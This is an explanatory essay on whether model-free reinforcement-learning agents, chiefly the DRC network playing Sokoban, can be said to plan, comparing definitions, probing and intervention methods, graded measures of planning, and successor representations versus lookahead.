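# Planning in reinforcement-learning agents: all-or-nothing or a matter of degree

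## What the question is and which agents it concerns

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns to act from rewards, which are numerical scores that follow its actions. Planning in this field usually means choosing an action by predicting and evaluating the results of possible future actions. Some agents plan because their designers gave them a model that predicts the next situation and a procedure that uses the model to compare courses of action. Other agents start without either, as general-purpose neural networks with random weights, and training adjusts those weights only to increase reward. Yet some of these networks solve puzzles that seem to require foresight, because one careless early move can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

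Whether such an agent plans depends partly on what happens inside it and partly on how we define planning. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) illustrate the difficulty in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* with a thought experiment in which a deep network learns from examples to imitate a planning program almost perfectly. The network would count as planning if the definition required only foresight in its behaviour, but not if it required explicit look-ahead. There may also be no good yes-or-no answer, because planning consists of several abilities, and an agent can have some of them or have them weakly.

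### Policies, values and models

An agent's *policy* is its rule for acting: given everything observed so far, it assigns a probability to each available action. Training aims to raise the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, in which later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{t' \geq t} \gamma^{\,t'-t} R_{t'}$$

Here $R_{t'}$ is the reward at time $t'$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is no greater than 1. The *value* of a situation is the average return the agent would get by following its current policy from there. Guez and colleagues' agents output both a policy and a value estimate. The training algorithm makes an action more probable when it leads to a higher return than the value estimate predicted, and less probable when the return is lower. It also moves the value estimate towards the actual returns. This procedure does not require the network to predict what the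 world will look like after a move.

Learning of this sort is *model-free*, meaning that the designers supply no world model. A world model is anything in an agent that predicts what follows from an action. In *model-based* learning, the agent has an explicit world model, a separate component that the designers either program from known rules or train on experience. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing agent from 2020 that learns a model of its environment and runs an algorithm called Monte Carlo tree search on it. The algorithm grows a tree of possible move sequences, estimates how good the resulting positions are, explores the promising branches more and selects a move.

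Designers vary in how much of the planning process they build in. They programmed AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, with both the rules of its games and the search. An agent called Thinker learns how to search, but still uses an explicit model to do so. The agents considered here have neither an explicit model nor an explicit search, so if they plan at all, their planning is *implicit*, meaning that it takes place in the network's learned internal activity.

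The term "model-free" is used in two ways. It can mean that the agent learned without a built-in world model, or that it chooses actions using *cached values*, estimates of future reward that it looks up rather than recomputes, without predicting outcomes. An agent that is model-free in the first sense may still predict outcomes when it chooses, because training by reward favours whatever internal computation earns reward. A blog post on Bush and colleagues' work, *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, accordingly describes the agent as "nominally model-free" and proposes that its internal state acts as an implicit world model.

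The competing explanation is that the agent has learned many *heuristics*, rules that pick an action from present features without evaluating its later consequences. For example, the rule "Never push a box into an empty corner" prevents a later failure, but an agent need not represent the future to follow it. An agent with enough such rules could behave much as if it had foresight.

Planning can also be classified by when it happens. In *decision-time planning*, an agent chooses its present action by predicting and evaluating the consequences of possible future actions. In *background planning*, it uses a model or replayed experience to improve its policy before it faces the decision. A chess player who works out a line at the board is planning at decision time, while one who plays a move remembered from the previous night's analysis did the planning in the background. The dispute about model-free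 agents is over decision-time planning, so "planning" on its own will refer to that.

### Sokoban

Most of the evidence comes from agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a walled grid. In the version these researchers use, the playable area is 8 by 8 squares, with four boxes and four targets. The agent completes a level by getting every box onto a target. It can step up, down, left or right (some versions also let it stay put), and it can push boxes but not pull them. If it steps onto a box's square, the box moves one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box blocks the way, in which case nothing moves.

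Because the agent cannot pull boxes, some mistakes cannot be undone. To push a box away from a wall, the agent would have to stand where the wall is. So a box that reaches a long wall can only slide along it, and a box in a corner stays there. If the corner is not a target, the level can no longer be solved, though the agent may keep moving until the time limit of roughly 120 steps.

The rewards can also lead an agent to make a losing move. In Bush and colleagues' version, the agent gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for completing the level, and it loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. They designed some levels in which a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns a point immediately but seals the corridor. At their training discount factor of 0.97,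 a bonus of 10 due in 30 steps is worth $10 \times 0.97^{30}$, or about 4, so the agent gives up more than it gains by taking the immediate point. To avoid this move, its computation must include a prediction or a very apt rule that accounts for the reward lost by blocking the corridor.

Bush and colleagues also cite a 1997 proof that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the puzzle. The proof concerns boards of any size, so it does not by itself show that a given 8-by-8 level is hard. The supply of levels matters more for a learning agent. Guez and colleagues generated 900,000 training levels in the easiest set alone and kept others for testing, so an agent cannot succeed just by memorizing which move went with which board. It could still succeed by learning good general rules,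 which also apply to new boards.

### The DRC agent, from board to action

The agents that Guez and colleagues introduced are called Deep Repeated ConvLSTMs, or DRCs. DRC(D,N) has D recurrent layers and runs them N times for each move. Most of the detailed work concerns DRC(3,3), a small network. The original has about 2 million adjustable weights, and the version trained in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) has 1.29 million. Guez and colleagues found that these agents behaved like planners in that they coped with unfamiliar levels, learned from comparatively few levels, and solved more of them when given extra time before the first move.

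The network receives the board as an array of numbers. In Bush and colleagues' version, seven numbers describe each square, one for each possible content (wall, bare floor, box, agent, empty target, box on a target, agent on a target). The number matching the square's content is 1 and the rest are 0. Guez's and Taufeeque's groups instead use coloured images of a 10-by-10 board whose outer ring is wall. An encoder then turns the input into 32 numbers per square. The encoder is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small grid of weights at every position to compute each square's new numbers from the old ones at that square and close by.

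The encoded board goes to three ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM is a standard kind of recurrent network, a network whose memory persists from one step to the next, and a ConvLSTM is an LSTM with convolutional weights and a memory in the shape of a grid. Each layer has a cell state $c$, its longer-term memory, and an output $h$. At every update the layer computes three sets of gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much old memory to keep ($f$), how much new material $\tilde{c}$ to write ($i$) and how much of the result to pass on ($o$):

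$$c \leftarrow f \odot c + i \odot \tilde{c}, \qquad h = o \odot \tanh(c)$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entrywise multiplication. The gates and the new material depend on the encoded board, the layer's own previous output and the output of the layer beneath. The bottom layer instead uses the top layer's output from the previous pass. The convolutions reach only one square in each direction, so every layer also receives a summary of its last output, pooled over the whole board. This lets information cross the board without moving square by square.

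One pass through the three layers is a *tick*, and DRC(3,3) makes three ticks per move. Write $F$ for a tick, $e_t$ for the encoded board at move $t$, and $s_{t-1}$ for the memory of all three layers after the previous move. Then

$$s_t = F(F(F(s_{t-1}, e_t), e_t), e_t)$$

Each of the three layers has its own weights and reuses them on every tick, so a move takes nine layer updates in a row with only three sets of weights. The memory $s_t$ carries over to the next move, so a computation that is unfinished after three ticks can continue. Researchers use this by adding *thinking steps*, time steps in which the agent processes the board but its move is not carried out. Each thinking step gives DRC(3,3) three more ticks.

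After the last tick, the network joins the top layer's output to the encoded board and flattens them into one list. It then uses this list to compute a score for each action, which gives the policy, and a single number, the value estimate. During training, the agent picks actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely. Once trained, Bush and colleagues' agent always takes the highest-scoring action.

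The hidden state keeps the layout of the board until that flattening. In Bush and colleagues' agent, each layer's memory consists of 32 grids of numbers, called *channels*, each with 8 rows and 8 columns. A natural first guess is that whatever the network computes about the square in row 3, column 5 is stored at row 3, column 5 of its memory. The architecture does not guarantee this, but it makes the guess easy to test. Researchers can also view a single channel as a picture laid over the board, as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) does. The architecture also makes the agent unusually well suited to a game on a grid, where what happens to a square depends mostly on its neighbours.

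That good fit is a reason to ask about other agents too. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports that recurrent agents trained with model-free methods in a quite different, open-ended environment also showed behaviour that people usually associate with model-based agents.

### Reading activations and editing them

Behaviour alone has trouble separating prediction from clever rules, so researchers turn to the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier, separate from the agent, that researchers train to read one specified fact from those numbers. Bush and colleagues ask of each square, for instance, whether the agent will later push a box off it and, if so, which way the next such push will go. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never, and the correct one comes from letting the agent finish the level and recording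 what it did. The probe takes the 32 cell-state numbers $g$ that a layer holds at the square and computes a score for each answer $k$,

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

and the highest score is its reading. Only the probe's weights $w_k$ change in this training; the agent's stay as they were. Five answers and 32 numbers make 160 weights, and the small size matters, because a large and flexible classifier might work out the agent's future moves for itself. As a further check, Bush and colleagues train probes of the same kind on the raw board. If those did nearly as well, the good readings would say little about the agent.

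Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the information is present. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues point out that the network may not be using this information, which can be a by-product that no later step depends on. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of language-model agents to rank the available moves on a small navigation grid. At 34 to 58 percent of decision points, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move but the agent chose a worse one.

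An *intervention* tests for use. Researchers edit the activations while the agent runs and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted. The probe supplies the recipe, since adding its weights for answer $k$ makes a square's activations read more like $k$:

$$g \leftarrow g + w_k$$

Bush and colleagues use levels where a short and a long route lead to the same place and the agent normally takes the short one. They add the "never" weights along the short route and the weights for a direction at the start of the long one. The test counts as a success only if the agent then solves the level by the long route. They repeat it with random vectors of similar size, because any crude edit can change a network's behavior. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues make a gentler edit, the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a chosen value.

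A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. The edit may have been too weak to have an effect, or so strong that it pushed the activations outside the range seen in training and disrupted the agent's behaviour. The best direction for reading a fact may also be a poor one for changing behaviour. Luo and colleagues got weak and inconsistent effects from edits along their probe's direction, and more consistent ones along a direction derived from how activations naturally differ when the values of the moves differ. A successful intervention shows that the stored information affects action, but not how the information got there. The agent could be following a stored route without ever having compared it with another.

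### Two separate questions

Even if probes and interventions show that a DRC agent stores a route and that this route governs its moves, that would not settle whether planning comes in degrees. An agent might predict some consequences of a move and miss others, look five moves ahead or fifty, or fix a bad route only when it has extra time. If planning varies in these ways, asking how much an agent plans, and in which respects, is more useful than asking whether it plans.

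Whether planning must be a separate part of the agent is a different question. MuZero has a distinct search procedure, which one could switch off and leave the rest of the agent in place. DRC(3,3) has no such part in its design. The same three layers have to recognise boxes, avoid walls, choose the next step and, if the agent plans at all, do the planning.

Whether an agent has a separate planner and whether planning comes in degrees are independent questions. MuZero has a distinct search procedure, but the search can examine many continuations or only a handful, so an agent with a separate planner can still plan more or less. A network with no separate planner might meet even a strict definition of planning, with the computation spread across layers that also do other things.

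## What counts as planning, and in what ways it could come in degrees

Researchers in several fields have defined planning, and which systems count as planning depends on the definition. Four systems illustrate the differences. MuZero runs a tree search over a learned model before every move. A simulator-trained agent, which has practised in a simulated copy of its world, maps each situation directly to an action. A delivery robot follows a route that its owner typed in. A DRC agent, if the evidence from Sokoban holds up, stores a route in its memory and changes it when the route would fail.

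### What each definition requires

In classical AI, whose programs reason with symbols, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal. Bush and colleagues, who compare the older definitions, describe this as a search problem. A program that works out a complete Sokoban solution before making a move fits this definition exactly. MuZero fits it less well, because it maximises a sum of rewards, needs no goal state, and commits only to the next move after each search.

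Bush and colleagues cite Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning for background planning, which uses a model to improve a policy or value estimates. The classic case is Sutton's 1991 algorithm Dyna, in which the model generates simulated experience and the agent learns from it much as it would from real experience. The simulator-trained agent is a product of background planning, even though it predicts nothing when it acts. A DRC agent is not a product of it, since its training involves no model.

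*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) defines planning as using a learned or given model to construct imagined trajectories or plans, whether at decision time or in the background. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) reports a related criterion from Moerland and colleagues (2022), who define a model as reversible access to the workings of the environment. Such access lets a system query the outcome of one action, go back, and query another. Under either definition, a DRC agent cannot plan, regardless of its internal computation, because its designers gave it no model to query. This convention is sensible for classifying algorithms, but it rules out planning in model-free agents without examining them.

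Neuroscientists cannot rely on such a convention, since no designer labelled the parts of a brain. Mattar and Lengyel (2022), whom Bush and colleagues quote, define planning as selecting an action or a sequence of actions by how desirable the outcomes are. This definition covers one-step choices and leaves open how the brain represents the outcomes. In a sense, it also covers an agent that picks the action with the highest cached value, because that value summarises how well things turned out in the past. To exclude that agent, the definition would have to require that a planner predict the outcomes when it chooses.

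Bush and colleagues propose that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. How it makes the predictions does not matter. The delivery robot does not meet these conditions because it never evaluates its route, but a DRC agent may.

Taufeeque and colleagues define having a plan separately from searching for one. A plan, for them, is a sequence of future actions, and a network *causally represents* its plan if a simple model $m$, such as a linear probe, can read the plan from the network's state:

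$$a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k) \quad \text{on average, for } k > t$$

Here $z_t$ is the network's current internal state, $s_k$ is a hypothetical later state of the environment, and $a_k$ is the agent's action there. Editing $z_t$ so that $m$ reads out a different plan must also change the agent's actions to match that plan. *Search* is the further ability to generate several whole or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the best. The delivery robot passes the test for a causally represented plan because changing its stored route changes where it drives, but it does not search.

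An agent can meet one of these definitions but not the other. Suppose it plans a single route, predicts that a box will get stuck halfway, and repairs that stretch. It meets Bush and colleagues' three conditions. But it never considers two plans at once and picks the better one, so on a natural reading of Taufeeque and colleagues' definition, it does not search. The original and repaired routes could still be counted as two plans compared one after the other, and the definition's wording does not quite rule this out. Part of the disagreement over whether Sokoban agents search may come from this difference between the definitions.

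### "Explicit" and "implicit" describe how planning is built

Bush and colleagues also sort agents by how much of the world model and of the search procedure people built by hand.

| | World model known in advance | World model learned | No explicit world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search handcrafted | AlphaZero | MuZero | – |
| Search partly learned | MCTSNet | I2A | – |
| Search fully learned | – | Thinker | – |
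| No explicit search | – | – | DRC |

MCTSNet and I2A, two agents from 2017 and 2018, use a hand-built structure to explore imagined futures but learn some of the parts, such as how to interpret the results. DRC is the only agent in its corner of the table. Bush and colleagues list it only as a potential example because nobody had shown before their work whether it planned.

The meaning of "explicit" is unclear in this scheme. Bush and colleagues call a search algorithm explicit if it relies on handcrafted rather than learned elements, but one row of their table lists explicit search algorithms that are fully learned. It makes more sense to call a model or planner explicit if the designers set aside a separate component for it and training filled that component in. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) uses the word roughly this way. Its system, RP1, has a separately trained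 world model and a learned planner. The planner runs the current plan through the model, receives the predicted value and the direction in which to change the actions to raise it, and revises the plan. RP1 belongs beside Thinker because it learns its rule for revising plans but still has a separate planner.

Moving down or to the right in the table means less handcrafting, but not necessarily less planning. Under this classification, an implicit planner could look further ahead than an explicit one.

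*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) sorts agents into explicit planners, implicit planners and non-planners, which are easy to mistake for points on a scale. Implicit planners have no learned world model or explicit planning algorithm but show planning-like behaviour. Non-planners do not show this behaviour and typically do badly at tasks that need planning. Taken literally, these definitions make any agent with good enough heuristics an implicit planner. The labels are suitable for the paper's purpose of comparing how well an observer can predict different agents, but they cannot be used to determine whether an agent that behaves like a planner is actually planning.

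"Implicit" and "explicit" have other meanings elsewhere. Psychologists often call a process implicit when a person carries it out without being aware of it. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models, calls planning implicit if its representations lie in hidden activations and explicit if the model writes them out. A language model that prints a numbered plan before it starts work is therefore an explicit planner in this second sense, even if it has no built-in world model or search procedure.

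### The case for a yes-or-no answer

The best argument for treating planning as a yes-or-no property is that an agent's choice either depends on a prediction it makes when it chooses, about what its actions would lead to, or it does not. An agent that reads its actions from a look-up table, for example, makes no such prediction.

A Sokoban level with 40 floor squares and four identical boxes has about 3.3 million positions, since the boxes can occupy 91,390 different sets of squares and the agent can stand on any of the other 36. A computer could work backwards from the solved positions, find the best move in each position that still has a solution, and store the results in a table. An agent that looked up its moves in this table would play the level perfectly. It would avoid every trap and pass up an immediate point to keep a corridor open, all without predicting anything. Any planning would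 have happened while the computer filled in the table. Even with a table covering 900,000 levels of this size, or about 3 trillion moves, the agent would still only be looking up its moves.

The philosopher Ned Block developed the general form of this argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He defined *psychologism* as the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible circumstances, yet differ in whether their behaviour is intelligent. To defend the doctrine, Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a vast store of sensible conversations prepared in advance. He concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own, even though it answers as an intelligent person would.

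*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. This objection is weaker against the argument about planning. "Intelligent" might describe what a system can do, in which case behaviour could be enough to determine whether a system is intelligent. But decision-time planning is by definition a way of arriving at an action, so two agents that make all the same moves can differ in whether they plan.

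This point is about what planning is, and behaviour can still be evidence of planning. Nobody suspects Taufeeque and colleagues' DRC agent of being a plain look-up table, because its 1.29 million weights are far too few to store 3 trillion moves and it solves levels it wasn't trained on. The more serious alternative to planning is that the agent uses a compact set of heuristics.

### The same dispute about optimisers

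In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues also treat internal structure as decisive. They call a system an *optimiser* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Planning algorithms are one example. A bottle cap holds water in very well but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. On the same grounds, they hold that a tabular model, which learns the right output for each input separately, will never be an optimiser. They concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition and that it would be hard to tell whether a given network qualifies.

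Yet when Hubinger and colleagues work out which conditions favour optimisers, they treat optimisation as a quantity. They measure it in bits, one for each halving of the set of candidates, so picking one plan out of eight takes three bits. Suppose that training can spend $P$ bits, and that the environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a policy of its own. Producing a network that performs $x$ bits of optimisation whenever it runs costs training $f(x)$ bits. The other $P - f(x)$ bits go into ready-made responses and have to be shared among the $N$ situations, whereas the network can apply all $x$ of its own bits to whichever situation comes up. The total available in each situation is then

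$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

If each further bit of $x$ takes more training than the one before, the total is greatest where $f'(x) = N$ (provided that $P$ is large enough). In other words, adding run-time optimisation increases the total until one more bit would take $N$ bits of training. Ready-made responses work better when there are few kinds of situation, and run-time search when there are many. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable simplifications, but it shows how a definition that sounds all-or-nothing can depend on a quantity that comes in degrees. The look-up table has $x = 0$, but $x$ can also be 1 or 100.

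Abram Demski disputes the definition itself. In *Selection vs Control*, a response to Hubinger and colleagues, he argues that people use "optimiser" for two clusters of cases, selection and control, though he doesn't formally define the difference. *Control vs Selection*, an essay that takes up his distinction, gives a heat-seeking missile as an example of control, because it keeps turning towards more heat and so, with luck, reaches its target. Selection would be more like looking for the target with a device that can teleport you anywhere and back. Demski notes that Hubinger and colleagues ruled out control and discussed only selection, a choice he thinks "isn't obviously right".

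People in this argument agree about what the missile does but disagree about whether a particular word should apply to it. Much of the argument over planning is of this kind. The agent that repairs its single route is again a hard case. It adjusts its plan towards success much as the missile adjusts its course, but it does so before acting, when mistakes have no consequences.

### Four kinds of degree

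The look-up table also supplies an argument for degrees. Suppose that the table stores the value $V$ of each position instead of the best move, and give the agent a world model. It can now run every sequence of $k$ actions through the model, add up the predicted rewards, and look up the value of the position where the sequence ends:

$$\max_{a_1, \dots, a_k} \left[ \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma^{i-1} r_i + \gamma^{k} V(s_k) \right]$$

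With $k = 1$, the agent predicts a single step and uses the stored value for everything after it. As $k$ grows, the agent's estimate depends more on prediction and less on the stored value. At a discount factor of 0.97, the stored value has a weight of 0.97 after one step, 0.40 after thirty and 0.05 after a hundred. Once $k$ is above zero, there is no obvious point at which the agent becomes a planner.

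Planning can vary in more than depth of look-ahead, and people who say it comes in degrees may mean any of four things.

Calling planning a matter of degree may mean that an agent can meet some of the conditions for planning and not others. The delivery robot's plan governs its actions, but the robot never evaluates it. Luo and colleagues' language-model agents fell short in a different way, often representing the best move and then making a worse one. Scoring such agents one or two out of three would be misleading, because Bush and colleagues require all three conditions together. An agent that evaluates its options and ignores the result resembles a planner in some respects, but it isn't doing two-thirds of the planning. Counting conditions is still useful for describing how an agent falls short or for tracking its abilities as they appear during training.

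An agent can meet every condition more or less well, depending on how far ahead it looks, how accurately it predicts and how many alternatives it compares. In MuZero, an experimenter can adjust all three. Hamrick and colleagues gave it 25 simulated continuations per move in Sokoban and 150 in 9-by-9 Go. In other runs, they capped the depth of its search during training at one, two, three or five steps. Depth made little difference on most tasks. Even in Sokoban and Go, training with two-step search produced a reasonably good policy.

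The number of futures an agent examines is a poor measure of how well it plans, because examining more can lead to worse decisions. When Hamrick and colleagues let trained agents run 625 simulations per move, the median reward fell 4.7 percentage points below the baseline, possibly because small errors in the learned model add up. Replacing the tree search with breadth-first search, which tries all actions evenly instead of favouring promising ones, did far more harm. In Sokoban, an agent that tried all five actions this way and took the one with the highest estimated value did substantially worse than one that followed its learned policy with no search. The likely reason is that the value estimates were poor for moves the agent rarely made. An agent can also plan well while examining few futures. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* reports that its method, RP1, matched or beat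 the strongest existing planners with 9 runs of the world model per decision, where the best competing method used 9,000.

Agents can also differ in how often they plan. A commuter who works out a detour only when the usual road is closed plans rarely, though perhaps very well. MuZero searches before every move because its designers made it do so. A network without a built-in search might look far ahead at the start of a level and then mostly follow the resulting plan, and an average over all its moves would hide this. It is unclear how to rank an agent that looks fifty moves ahead once against one that looks two moves ahead every time. The first would probably do better on a level with an early trap, but the second might do better if boxes moved unpredictably.

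Finally, planning can contribute more or less to a particular action. If an experimenter can switch the planning off, a simple measure is how far it shifts the agent's action probabilities:

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a \left| \pi_{\text{with}}(a) - \pi_{\text{without}}(a) \right|$$

If the agent would push left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4 without planning, and planning changes these to 0.1 and 0.9, then $C$ is 0.5. When planning confirms what the agent would have done anyway, $C$ is zero, even if planning would have overruled a bad move. A fuller measure would also include whether planning makes a difference when the situation is changed.

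Hamrick and colleagues' results show how far the presence of planning and its contribution can diverge. They scored versions of MuZero on a scale from 0 percent, for an untrained policy, to 100 percent for the full agent. A version that used its model only one step ahead in training reached a median of 46.7 percent. Using deeper search only to compute what the policy should learn gave 68.5 percent, using it only to choose actions during training gave 66.7, and doing both gave 90.3. None of these versions searched when tested. Search at test time supplied the remaining 9.7 points, and of the eight tasks, only Go and Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a jointed pendulum, benefited strongly from it. So MuZero does a great deal of planning in the background sense, and it also searches before every move, but on most tasks that last search adds little to its reward. (Reward is an indirect measure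 here, since a search may change many moves that hardly matter.)

### Whether a threshold rescues the yes-or-no view

A threshold turns any graded quantity into a yes-or-no property, but it may separate agents that hardly differ. For example, if planning means looking at least five moves ahead, an agent that looks four moves ahead doesn't plan. Somebody who studies longer puzzles will want a different cut-off. The rule also doesn't help with an agent that looks only two moves ahead but compares a thousand alternatives, or one that looks fifty moves ahead once a day.

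A cut-off for planning is better justified if something else changes at that point. It would mark a real boundary, for example, if agents began to solve a whole class of levels once they looked a certain distance ahead, or if the parts of planning always appeared together during training. Researchers can test for such jumps. When Hamrick and colleagues varied search depth in MuZero, reward on most tasks changed little, which does not suggest a general jump.

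Zero is the only threshold that needs no such support. The yes-or-no view is right that an agent whose choices don't depend on predictions differs in kind from one whose choices depend on them even slightly. The look-up table is the first kind, so it doesn't plan. But we learn little about an agent from knowing that it plans, because an agent that looks one step ahead before one move in a thousand counts as planning, and so does AlphaZero. We can ask both whether an agent plans and how much, just as we can ask whether someone has savings and how much.

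Even the absence of planning is hard to establish in a trained network. Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of a causally represented plan requires that the plan can be read out "with sufficient accuracy", so someone has to choose a threshold. Interventions also usually succeed in only some cases. Another difficulty would remain even with better measurement. Suppose a channel becomes active whenever a box sits in a corner. It might represent where the box is now or that the box will never leave. Under the rules of Sokoban, a box in a corner can never be moved, so a probe cannot tell these apart. The difference depends on how the rest of the network uses the signal, particularly whether it uses it to work out what would follow from a push that the agent has not yet made.

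## How much of a world model planning needs

To work out what a push would lead to, an agent needs something that predicts the result, but the prediction can be very incomplete. The agent might know only what one move does to the nearby squares, or roughly where the boxes will end up but not the moves in between. The term *world model* is also loose. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply it to video generators, learned simulators and much else, and that different models may cover different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction.

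Several methods of choosing actions lie between looking everything up and simulating everything. They can all produce the same behaviour on a familiar task. Their behaviour differs when something changes, because the methods differ in which changes they can adapt to immediately and which require relearning.

### Four ways to value a move

The cheapest method stores a cached value, $Q(s,a)$, for each action $a$ in each state $s$. After a move that brings reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, a standard rule called Q-learning corrects the estimate:

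$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The bracket compares the old estimate with the reward just received plus the best cached value in the new state, so information about a distant reward spreads backwards one state at a time. The first time an agent finds a reward at the end of a corridor, only the value of the last move rises. On the next trip, the value of the move before it rises too. The cached value doesn't record where the reward was, so if the reward moves, the agent can correct the value only by making the trip again.

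Full simulation recomputes the value whenever the agent needs it. The agent has a model $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$, and an estimate $R(s')$ of the reward for arriving there:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[R(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

The same expression appears on both sides of the equation, so the agent has to expand it state by state until every possible future ends. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes this as building a tree with the current state at its root and searching it for the best policy. With four actions available in each state, the tree contains about a million sequences of ten actions and about $10^{18}$ of thirty.

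An agent can avoid most of this cost with the combination described earlier, a few predicted steps followed by cached values. For $h$ steps:

$$Q_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[R(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{h-1}(s',a')\right], \qquad Q_0 = Q_{\text{cached}}$$

This is *depth-limited lookahead*, and it becomes full simulation once $h$ is large enough to reach the end of every possible future.

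The *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, divides the work differently. The agent caches predictions about where it will go, and keeps them separate from what it will earn there. As *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* sets it out, the agent stores for each pair of states the expected number of future visits to $s'$ after starting in $s$, with later visits counting for less:

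$$M(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \geq 0} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}(s_t = s') \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right], \qquad V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}(s_t = s')$ is 1 if the agent is in $s'$ at time $t$ and 0 otherwise. To value a state, the agent multiplies the expected visits by the present rewards and adds up the results, without simulating anything. If $T$ is the matrix of one-step transition probabilities under the agent's current policy, then, as *Reward Bases* shows by regrouping terms,

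$$M = I + \gamma T + \gamma^2 T^2 + \cdots$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which counts the starting state, and each further term adds the places the agent may be one step later. The successor representation therefore sums over the whole future, but only the future that follows from the agent's usual behaviour. The agent can learn $M$ from experience using much the same correction as Q-learning, which works backward one step at a time. As a result, $M$ is slow to adjust to changed routes, just as cached values are slow to adjust to any change.

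Neither kind of table is practical for Sokoban. The level with 3.3 million positions described earlier would need about 13 million cached action values, and its successor matrix would have about 11 trillion entries, most of them zero. A network that uses either method has to compute the entries from general features of the board. The tables are still useful for seeing what each method can and cannot do.

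### A small maze with two changes

Take a maze with five places. From the start S, going left leads to A and then to C, where the agent collects 10 points. Going right leads to B and then to D, where it collects 6. There is only one way on from A and from B, the game ends at C or D, and there is no discounting. After enough practice, every method values left at 10 and right at 6, and chooses left. (For the successor representation, suppose that the agent keeps a separate row of expected visits for each action at S. The row for left has one visit to A and one to C.)

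In Test 1, the agent starts directly in C and finds that C is now worth only 1 point. In Test 2, the rewards are the original 10 and 6, but A now leads to D and B leads to C. The agent learns this by starting several times from A and from B. It doesn't return to S in either test until it has to choose there again. In both tests, it should switch to going right.

| Method | Before the change | Test 1: C is worth 1 | Test 2: A leads to D, B to C |
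|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values | 10 against 6: left | 10 against 6: left | 10 against 6: left |
| Successor representation | 10 against 6: left | 1 against 6: **right** | 10 against 6: left |
| One-step lookahead | 10 against 6: left | 10 against 6: left | 6 against 10: **right** |
| Two-step lookahead | 10 against 6: left | 1 against 6: **right** | 6 against 10: **right** |

The agent with only cached values chooses wrongly both times because it has not corrected its two values at S. In Test 2 it learns that A is now worth 6 and B is worth 10, but it cannot apply this to its choice at S until it goes from S to A or B again.

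The successor representation handles Test 1. Its row for left still correctly predicts a visit to C, and multiplying by the new reward gives 1. In Test 2 the same row is out of date. The agent has just seen A lead to D, but that experience started from A, so it changed the row for A and not the row for S, which still predicts a visit to C.

One-step lookahead does the opposite, failing Test 1 and passing Test 2. In Test 1, the agent predicts that left leads to A, but its cached value for A is still 10 because it has not returned there since the reward changed. In Test 2, it has visited both A and B, so their cached values are correct and one step of prediction is enough. Two-step lookahead simulates the whole maze and passes both tests.

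Dolan and Dayan call model-based and model-free control two ends of a spectrum, but not every method has a clear place between them. If methods could all be ranked from less planning to more, each should cope with every change that a lower-ranked one copes with. The successor representation and one-step lookahead each pass the test that the other fails, so there is no good reason to rank either above the other. Both rank above cached values and below two-step lookahead.

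Their strengths can also be combined. Suppose an agent looks one step ahead and then, at A or B, uses that place's successor row instead of a cached value. In Test 1, it finds that A leads to C, which is now worth 1. In Test 2, it uses the rows it has just corrected for A and B. It passes both tests with one step of simulation, so two agents that look equally far ahead can differ in how much they know about what happens beyond the steps they simulate.

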